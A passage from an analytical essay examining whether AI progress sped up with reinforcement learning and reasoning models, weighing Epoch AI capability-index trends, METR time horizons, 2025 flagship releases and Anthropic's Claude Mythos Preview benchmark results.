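The result also held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another drew straight lines between successive records and counted every day equally, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

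Epoch AI was much less sure about the shape of the acceleration. When it left out single models or short stretches of data, several curves that keep accelerating performed about as well as the two lines. The difference matters a lot for forecasting, because two lines imply that progress sped up once and will continue at the new rate, while an exponential implies that progress will be faster still next year.

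### A steady rate since September 2024

The next few months of data helped to distinguish between these possibilities. Using scores as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for the 13 reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the 10 models without reasoning, which run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

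The rate of improvement has hardly changed during the reasoning era. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate should have been clearly higher if progress had kept accelerating, or lower if RL had used up its easy gains, as the catch-up argument predicts.

The 13 individual records also stayed close to the line, all within about 2.2 points of it, which is less than two months of progress. A line naturally runs near the points used to fit it, but a model a year ahead of the trend would still have stood out. The list has one important omission, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release.

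The two lines also give a rough estimate of how much the level jumped when reasoning models arrived. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals nearly nine months of progress at the old rate, or four months at the new one.

That is at most a modest discontinuity, and it is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for a new record on that date is about 133 to 141 on the reasoning line and about 127 to 138 on the other, so the ranges overlap heavily.

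The rate of progress before reasoning models is debatable. GPT-4 was a big step up from GPT-3.5, so a trend line that starts just after that step is flatter than one that starts before it. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which included models from before GPT-4, put the old rate at about 8 points a year instead of 6. If the old rate was 8, reasoning models progress about 1.75 times as fast as their predecessors, and the September 2024 jump equals about seven months of progress at that rate.

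### The same change in METR's data

METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives shorter doubling times for recent models on both the original and the enlarged task sets.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
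| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses the old estimates for those models in both columns. In the other rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the enlarged task set. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a small part to new testing software. The two columns also cover slightly different models. On the enlarged set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

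The choice of tasks therefore probably affects the trend more than the human times do, at least in the variations that ErnestScribbler could try. He couldn't account for the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the doubling time.

Fithian found that 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. The best models' time horizons were crossing that range when METR's trend steepened. METR originally estimated a horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from measuring capability by task length.

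The scale can't account for all of the speedup, though, because horizons kept growing quickly after they left the easy range. From o1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, they rose from 39 to 137 minutes, doubling every 4.2 months. At the old rate, GPT-5 would have reached only about 84 minutes.

METR's November 2026 update supports the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold if they doubled every seven months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

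The new tasks make exact comparisons with earlier rates unreliable. Still, 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the two recent rates METR had found for the enlarged set in January, so there is no clear sign of a second acceleration or a slowdown. The ECI trend is similar. If 5 points roughly equal one doubling, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months.

### Tasks without an automatic check

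WeirdML was the exception in Epoch AI's April report. Progress on it showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions may explain this, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the work that companies have recently trained models to do with RL. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in the rate.

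Progress on WeirdML has been fast as well as steady. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into human working time and finds that the horizon doubled about every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is close to METR's faster, recent rate, although the two use different tasks and different estimates of human time. Models seem to have improved quickly on WeirdML throughout this period, so the steady rate does not mean that progress on its tasks lagged after RL was introduced.

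Its figures suggest a possible jump between June and September 2024, when the horizon more than tripled, from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.2 hours for o1-preview. At the overall rate, it would have grown by about 50% in those three months. But the 95% ranges run from 59 minutes to 3.5 hours for the older model and from 4.2 to 10.5 hours for the newer one, so the true increase could have been far smaller.

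Epoch AI also questions how broadly its result applies. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies have deliberately worked to improve their models and which suit RL best. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that needs a person to judge it, but Epoch AI had no measure of such work that covered enough years to test this.

The index could also exaggerate progress. *Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that developers can train for high scores on particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. This would affect the trend only if developers did this more after 2024 than before, in which case the slope would rise even if general ability didn't improve any faster.

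METR's newer tests give some idea of how models do when answers are hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is harder to use for such work because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. For example, it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

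These results show the level of ability but not the rate of improvement. A model can be weak at something and still be improving quickly. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and METR reports that horizons in several other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different starting points. No one has yet shown whether progress in those fields also accelerated in 2024.

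Performance on real work may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to use the faster trend to forecast how much work AI can take over, though it doesn't disprove a change in the rate.

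### Did RL cause the acceleration?

The timing of the acceleration makes it harder to attribute to the training of reasoning models. The bend that Epoch AI found in the ECI came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the latest date in the 90% range for the bend, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before that release.

Part of the problem comes from forcing the two lines to meet. In Epoch AI's later analysis, where they were free to stand apart, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher in September 2024 and rose 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line after

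4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

which is early February 2024. So a method that allows a bend but no jump would tend to put the bend in the first half of 2024, even if nothing had really changed until September. METR's data, which Epoch AI analysed in the same way, puts the bend in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. Two measures of the same industry thus disagree by six months, one on each side of the first reasoning models.

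The scores of models without reasoning are harder to explain away. These are some of their records in the data that Epoch AI used.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record score barely moved in the first year and rose by 11 points in the second. It had already gained 3.5 points by June 2024, three months before o1-preview was released. The first year may look flat partly because GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% range of about 121 to 130. But the second year's gain was still much faster than the fitted line's 6 points a year, which averages the two years. Before reasoning models arrived, something was already speeding up progress in models that didn't reason at length.

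RL could still explain the part of the acceleration that reasoning models do not. A company can reward a model for code that passes its tests without training it to write a long chain of thought, and companies seldom say when they began to do this. Better training data, particularly for programming, is another possible cause. Models released after September 2024 may also have learned from the output of reasoning models. The timing is therefore evidence against reasoning models being the only cause of the acceleration, but much weaker evidence against RL in general.

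DeepSeek provides the cleanest comparison in the public data, because it built R1 from the same base model as V3. On the ECI, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 the following month. The difference of 6.6 points is about a year of progress at the old rate, and neither a larger base model nor better pretraining data can account for it. The difference was much smaller on METR's tasks, where V3 had a horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had a horizon of 27 minutes, little more than half a doubling.

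R1 also writes far more than V3 before it answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of RL with that of extra inference compute. The reasoning line as a whole has the same problem, because Epoch AI generally uses scores from models on high thinking settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

The March 2025 update to V3 still answered without a long chain of thought but scored 137.1, closing about 4 points of the 6.6-point gap. This is limited evidence that better training could deliver much of the gain without the extra inference compute, although DeepSeek may have improved other things in the update.

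Industry-wide trends can also combine changes that happened at different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, argues that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, a search for a single industry-wide date and cause is unlikely to succeed.

### The missing effect of base-model size

These trends are good evidence that progress sped up during 2024, perhaps with a one-time jump equal to several months of progress when reasoning models appeared. They can't show how much of the gain came from larger base models, or whether a larger base model makes RL more effective, as it did in the controlled experiments. To estimate either, an analyst would need to know how much compute each company used for pretraining and for RL on each model.

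Outsiders mostly have to guess how much compute went into training a model. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, with a 90% range that spans more than a factor of five. For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, so using those figures to explain benchmark scores would be circular. For Grok 4, it assumed that RL used between a tenth as much compute as pretraining and an equal amount, which is too wide a range to separate the effects of the two.

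Better estimates alone wouldn't be enough, because the record contains few cases where pretraining and RL both grew sharply at once. For a model that combines the two, the trend line is still a sensible starting estimate, but its past accuracy is weaker evidence that the estimate will hold.

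## Flagship releases of 2025 and the jump that did not come

In 2025, companies scaled up RL very quickly, and OpenAI and xAI released models with far more pretraining than their earlier ones. This makes the year the closest thing to a public test of whether the two together produce a jump. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought a jump would look like models with a time horizon of 8 hours by about August.

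### The case for 8 hours

The idea dates from around December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, up from 48.9% for o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 78.3% to 87.7%. These were big gains for a few months' work, and too few reasoning models existed for anyone to know whether such gains were normal.

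In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*, from July 2025, Greenblatt looked back on why a jump had seemed possible. He had reasoned that RL compute was still low, so companies could increase it quickly. OpenAI seemed to have used RL mostly on problems that a model answers in one turn, and might not have tried hard on agentic software engineering, where the model edits files, runs tests and corrects itself over many steps. Larger pretraining runs might also still help a lot, if earlier ones had gone wrong for more or less accidental reasons. Only the last reason involves a larger base model, so the jump could have come from RL alone.

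In August, Greenblatt wrote that he had thought it plausible for a model to reach an 8-hour horizon, mostly solve SWE-bench Verified, and score perhaps 75% to 80% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. He wrote this after the fact, and it was never his central forecast. The horizon of o1 was 39 minutes in December 2024. To reach 8 hours by August, horizons would have had to double about every two months, more than three times as fast as METR's long-run trend. Such a model would have been nearly 18 months ahead of that trend.

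### GPT-4.5, a larger base model without reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI gave it some ordinary post-training but didn't train it to reason at length. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with the earlier general model GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini.

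| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o and clearly worse than o3-mini. METR's estimate of its time horizon, which OpenAI (2025) published in the system card, also fell in between, at around 30 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 39 for o1.

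GPT-4.5 performed about as well as pretraining trends predicted. tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that GPT-4.5 fell on or above the line. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, likewise says in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* that it matched projections from earlier models. On the ECI, it was about 2 points above Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning, but about 6 points below the trend for reasoning models. Pretraining was still producing the expected gains, but RL had become a much more efficient way to raise scores in mathematics and programming.

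In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

GPT-4.5 had a much larger base model but no large-scale RL, and it didn't produce a jump. This is little evidence about what the two would do together. OpenAI expected them to complement each other, and wrote that models like GPT-4.5 would become "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents".

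### o3 and Grok 4, with much more RL

OpenAI released o3 in April. OpenAI (2025) reports using an order of magnitude more training compute and inference-time reasoning, with clear gains from each. The base model was reportedly still GPT-4o. The released version scored slightly lower than the one OpenAI had announced in December. Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3, o4-mini reasoning AI model* lists the released version at 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 83.3% on GPQA.

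METR estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes, well over twice o1's. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after o1, they would have reached about 58 minutes by o3's release, so o3 was roughly five months ahead of that trend. However, METR gives a range of 48 to 165 minutes for o3, which includes the 58 minutes the trend predicted.

Anthropic's models were less impressive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February, and Claude Opus 4 reached 86 minutes in May, a little below o3. Greenblatt had thought that RL on agentic software engineering might be an easy way to make a massive difference. These releases persuaded him that it probably wasn't, or at least that Anthropic hadn't managed it.

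xAI made the boldest attempt. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company describes Grok 3 as its great increase in pretraining and Grok 4 as its great increase in RL, which it ran "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4 had ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times as much as any rival's model.

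Elon Musk's claim that training increased tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4 is harder to accept. If pretraining used about the same compute for both models and RL then used as much again, the total only doubled. The tenfold figure makes sense if it refers to RL alone.

According to xAI, Grok 4 had both a large base model and large-scale RL. Some of its scores were excellent. It reached 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 Heavy, which works on several attempts in parallel, scored 50.7% on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test on which o3 had scored 24.9% with tools.

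Grok 4's results on long software tasks were ordinary. METR estimated its time horizon at 109 minutes, only 15 minutes more than o3's. Even at the old rate, horizons should have grown by about 30 minutes in the twelve weeks between the two releases. At an 80% success rate, Grok 4's horizon was shorter than o3's, at 15 minutes compared with 20.

xAI reports "smooth performance gains" during the RL run, which is what the controlled experiments would suggest. Greenblatt didn't read much into Grok 4, because xAI might have done the scaling badly, perhaps with inefficient RL on low-quality tasks. That is a fair reason for caution, since ten times as much compute on poor tasks may be worth much less than it sounds. But without Grok 4 the evidence on combining the two is very thin.

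### GPT-5 and the August verdict

GPT-5 was a better test of a forecast because Greenblatt made a specific one a few weeks before the release. He expected a time horizon of 2.75 hours, starting from o3's 1.5 hours, assuming a doubling every four months, and rounding down slightly. A time horizon above 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would have counted as a large jump.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter on Greenblatt's forecast noted that the estimate would rise to 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, almost exactly what Greenblatt had predicted. On either figure, GPT-5's time horizon was less than double o3's.

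Other measures also showed no sudden jump. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about 6 points above o3. GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA, 5 points above o3. On the ECI, whose scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at almost exactly 150 on GPT-5's release date.

Others besides Greenblatt had expected more. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best score at that point was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. Coding time horizons roughly kept pace with the scenario, so the shortfall was partly specific to SWE-bench Verified.

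In August, Greenblatt wrote that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but that there had been no very large jumps despite large increases in RL and several serious training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

He also noticed that the year's results would fit a one-time bump with o3, followed by progress close to the old rate. Doubling every seven months, the old rate, would take o3's 94 minutes in April to about 136 minutes in August, and METR's figure for GPT-5 was 137.

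He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Several months without a jump had made the fastest scenarios less likely but gave him little evidence about the longer run.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog (2025) that most of the change came from the year as a whole and that GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing it up. A commenter on his July post objected that an idea about RL could be right but a year or two early. Someone who predicted in 2020 that companies would turn language models into mass-market chatbots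 would have looked wrong in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

### How large was GPT-5's base model?

Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among the training runs much bigger than GPT-4. But in the same post he thought it probably wasn't based on a substantially better pretrained model, and took this as a sign that OpenAI saw better returns from RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than its immediate predecessor.

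Epoch AI explains this by the relative cost of pretraining and RL. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new reasoning methods could deliver the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. More post-training on the smaller model could then raise its performance above GPT-4.5's.

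OpenAI could in principle have applied large-scale reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 too, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long. A larger model is slower and more expensive to train this way, the company would have needed more experiments and more training data, and competitors were already ahead in coding. If this is right, OpenAI skipped the most obvious experiment of 2025 because of deadlines and a shortage of compute for experiments, not because anyone had shown that it wouldn't work.

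A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested another possibility, that GPT-5 might be a small model "overtrained" on far more text than is usual for its size. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens uses about as much as one with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model is cheaper to run, so its price and speed would reveal little about how much pretraining it had. But SemiAnalysis reported that the GPT-5 series used the GPT-4o base model, which would mean there was no new pretraining run.

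These accounts disagree about GPT-5's compute, and OpenAI hasn't settled the matter. None of them makes it a clear case of large-scale RL on a GPT-4.5-sized base model. That limits what the missing jump can show:

| Release | Base model | RL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Much larger | No reasoning training |
| o3 | Reportedly unchanged | About ten times more |
| Grok 4 | Large, from a recent scale-up | About ten times more |
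| GPT-5 | Disputed, probably smaller than GPT-4.5 | More, amount unknown |

The 2025 releases are good evidence that rapidly scaling RL on a base model of familiar size doesn't make time horizons leap to 8 hours. They are much weaker evidence about doing the same to a far larger model, because only Grok 4 clearly fits that description, and the lack of a leap there has another plausible explanation.

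### Would the next RL scale-up be different?

Some people still expected a jump once companies had better RL environments, the simulated settings and tests in which models practise. Greenblatt replied in a September post that the existing trend already includes such improvements.

The post, published by Redwood Research, also discusses why environments might suddenly matter more. A company could move a lot of people and money into building them, but progress wouldn't speed up much if the work those people would otherwise have done was nearly as valuable.

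Greenblatt estimated that a leading company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough for a million of them at $1,000 each. He expected this spending to help a great deal, but commissioning that many tasks from skilled people takes time, so he thought the gains would arrive gradually and help maintain the existing trend.

Greenblatt gave a similar answer to the suggestion that AI models would soon build environments themselves. He argued that models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone, so there is no obvious point at which progress should jump. A reader thought he was underrating this route, since better models would build better environments, which would train better models. Greenblatt agreed that such a loop could speed up progress but didn't expect the effect to be large soon.

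One last reason to hope for a jump came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an experimental OpenAI model had just reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. If OpenAI had found a better way to check answers that a simple program can't mark, RL might be used for many new kinds of work. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same advance.

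Other readers disputed the premise that the trend already includes such improvements. That premise resembles the claim that share prices already reflect all public information, and it works best if companies can act promptly on every good idea. AI companies are short of staff and of compute for experiments, so a valuable improvement could sit unused for a year. Based on the earlier race to match OpenAI's chatbots, one reader estimated that companies take about two years to do a new kind of training well, which would put mature RL in 2026 or 2027. Another pointed out that the fast part of METR's trend was noisy and covered only about two years, so nobody should be very confident that it would stay straight.

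The objection about delays is the strongest, because improvements that companies have put off could arrive together. Greenblatt accepted that each promising new advance deserves some probability of beating the trend, but in retrospect he thought he had given RL too high a probability at the start of the year.

### November: Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Neither company disclosed the size of its base model or how much compute it used for RL, so the two releases can show whether a jump occurred but not what would have caused it.

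Google made a large gain with Gemini 3 Pro, but most of it was catching up with competitors. *tdko's Shortform* reports that METR estimated a horizon of only 39 minutes for a June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Wikipedia's *METR* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 3 hours 57 minutes. METR measured the newer model on its enlarged task set, which tends to give recent models longer horizons, but that can't explain a sixfold difference. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged set, so Gemini 3 Pro raised the industry record by very little.

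Opus 4.5 did set a record, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, compared with just under 2 hours for its August predecessor, Opus 4.1. However, the uncertainty range was far too wide to say much about one model. In the same month as the Opus 4.5 result, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

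The ranking of the November models depended on the measure. Epoch AI used ECI scores to predict time horizons, and AIgazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* gives the results as 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and about 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5. METR's measurements put Opus 4.5 ahead. Opus 4.5 was evidently much better at long software tasks than its general scores suggested. That looks more like the effect of targeted training than of a much larger base model, which should improve performance on nearly all tasks, but this explanation is only a guess.

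The next table compares the main releases with a trend that starts at o1's 39-minute horizon in December 2024 and doubles every seven months. All the horizons come from METR's original tasks.

| Release in 2025 | Time horizon | Old trend | Distance from the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February | About 30 minutes | 49 minutes | 5 months behind |
| o3, April | 94 minutes | 58 minutes | 5 months ahead |
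| Grok 4, July | 109 minutes | 75 minutes | 4 months ahead |
| GPT-5, August | 137 minutes | 84 minutes | 5 months ahead |
| Opus 4.5, November | 289 minutes | 119 minutes | 9 months ahead |
| Greenblatt's 8 hours, August | 480 minutes | 84 minutes | 18 months ahead |

If a model's horizon estimate is off by a factor of two, its place on the old trend shifts by seven months, so small differences here aren't meaningful. But the August models were far below 8 hours. Opus 4.5 was nine months ahead of the old trend, but that doesn't make it a discontinuity, because horizons had already been growing faster than that trend for some time. If they had doubled every four months from o3 onwards, they would have reached about 5.5 hours by late November, slightly more than METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

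These later results also weaken the idea of a bump at o3. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on its enlarged task set in January 2026, the doubling times between the releases changed a lot.

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 6.8 months | 4.5 months |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 3.3 months | 6.2 months |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |

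On the original tasks, progress slowed after o3 and then sped up sharply with Opus 4.5, but on the enlarged set the order is reversed. These patterns are probably noise rather than effects of a particular company's training methods. Over the whole period the two sets roughly agree, and the result on the original tasks is close to Greenblatt's 135 days.

He later revised that figure in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), putting the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, about half the historical doubling time. He was therefore right in August that there had been no very large jump, but he somewhat underestimated how fast the year's progress was overall. Progress in 2026 outpaced his forecast of a doubling every 170 days. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and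 Claude Mythos Preview went further in April.

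## The Claude Mythos Preview release of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company gave the model only to selected partners.

Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff widely use an early version of Mythos, starting on 24 February. Several outsiders think Mythos had a much larger base model than Opus and was trained on new RL tasks. If they are right, it comes close to the combination of a large base model and large-scale RL that the 2025 releases never properly tested.

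### Large gains in two months

The first evidence for a jump is the benchmark results. The last column of this table compares the odds of success (successes per failure), so that gains at scores near 100% can be compared with gains in the middle of the range.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
| GraphWalks (tracing links through a very long text) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 6.3 |
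| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| LAB-Bench FigQA (reading figures in biology papers) | 58.5% | 79.7% | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| OSWorld (using a computer by sight) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
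| MMMLU (academic knowledge in 14 languages) | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.2 |

Anthropic's models had previously been gaining a little over 2 points every two months on its capability index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 to 0.2 in the ECI formula, a gain of that size would multiply the odds of success by only 1.3 to 1.6. Most of the gains in the table are much larger, and they cover several kinds of work.

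The mathematics result is the hardest to attribute to memorization. The 2026 USAMO, a proof competition for American high-school students, took place in March, after Mythos's training data ended. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions.

Mythos also did better than Opus 4.6 at AI research. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those insights. They noted that the task had a clear and quick measure of success, unlike much AI research.

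One of Anthropic's own research tasks shows why no single comparison should be given too much weight. With the standard software around the model, Mythos made a piece of low-level code 399 times faster and Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times, so better tools closed the whole gap on that task without a new model.

The score on SWE-bench Verified is the most doubtful. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, puts the score ten months ahead of the trend. But it also notes that OpenAI audited part of the benchmark in February and found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the 500 problems. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos must have passed more than half of the faulty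 ones, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized some of the answers or guessed unusually well.

Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each answer with the reference solution. When it removed the 8% to 15% of problems whose answers looked most likely to be memorised from each SWE-bench test, Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. *How good is Mythos?* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the median memorisation probability was 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified. This is odd because the designers of SWE-bench Pro chose problems that were less likely to be in training data. Either more of those problems were in Mythos's training data than expected, or the check is unreliable. Even so, Mythos leads by 24 points on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic reports similar gains on private benchmarks that are not in any training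 data.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

To combine such results, Anthropic used the AECI, its version of the ECI. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then tested whether its own progress had sped up:

1. Take the highest AECI score of each Anthropic model, and leave out any model that didn't set a new company record.
2. Choose an earlier model as the breakpoint.
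3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the speed of progress has doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and about 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes used to calculate the lowest and highest ratios.

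| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slopes before the break are nearly identical, so almost all of the difference comes from the slopes after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is fitted to only two scores, those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so an error in either score would not show up in the fit. The two models came out a sixth of a year apart, so an error of 2 points in the gain between them would change the later slope by 12 points a year, which is most of the earlier slope.

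The choice of breakpoint would matter even if every score were exact. Suppose all the earlier models lay exactly on the old line and Mythos lay above it. If the faster line starts from the old one at the breakpoint and runs straight to Mythos, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the old line) / (months since the breakpoint)

For a model that is five months ahead, this gives:

| Months since the breakpoint | Slope ratio |
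|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 (Opus 4.6) | 3.5 |
| 4.4 (Opus 4.5) | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.4 |

If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a month later, on the old trend, the same Mythos would have produced a ratio of 6 instead of 3.5. So the ratio depends on how often a company releases models as well as on how good the newest one is. The ratio also counts the whole lead as a change in slope, because the lines cannot include a jump in level. Two months at 4.28 times the old rate equal 8.6 months of ordinary progress, which gave *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* its title. The essay also explored what would happen if time horizons began to double every month, though its author thought Mythos was probably an outlier.

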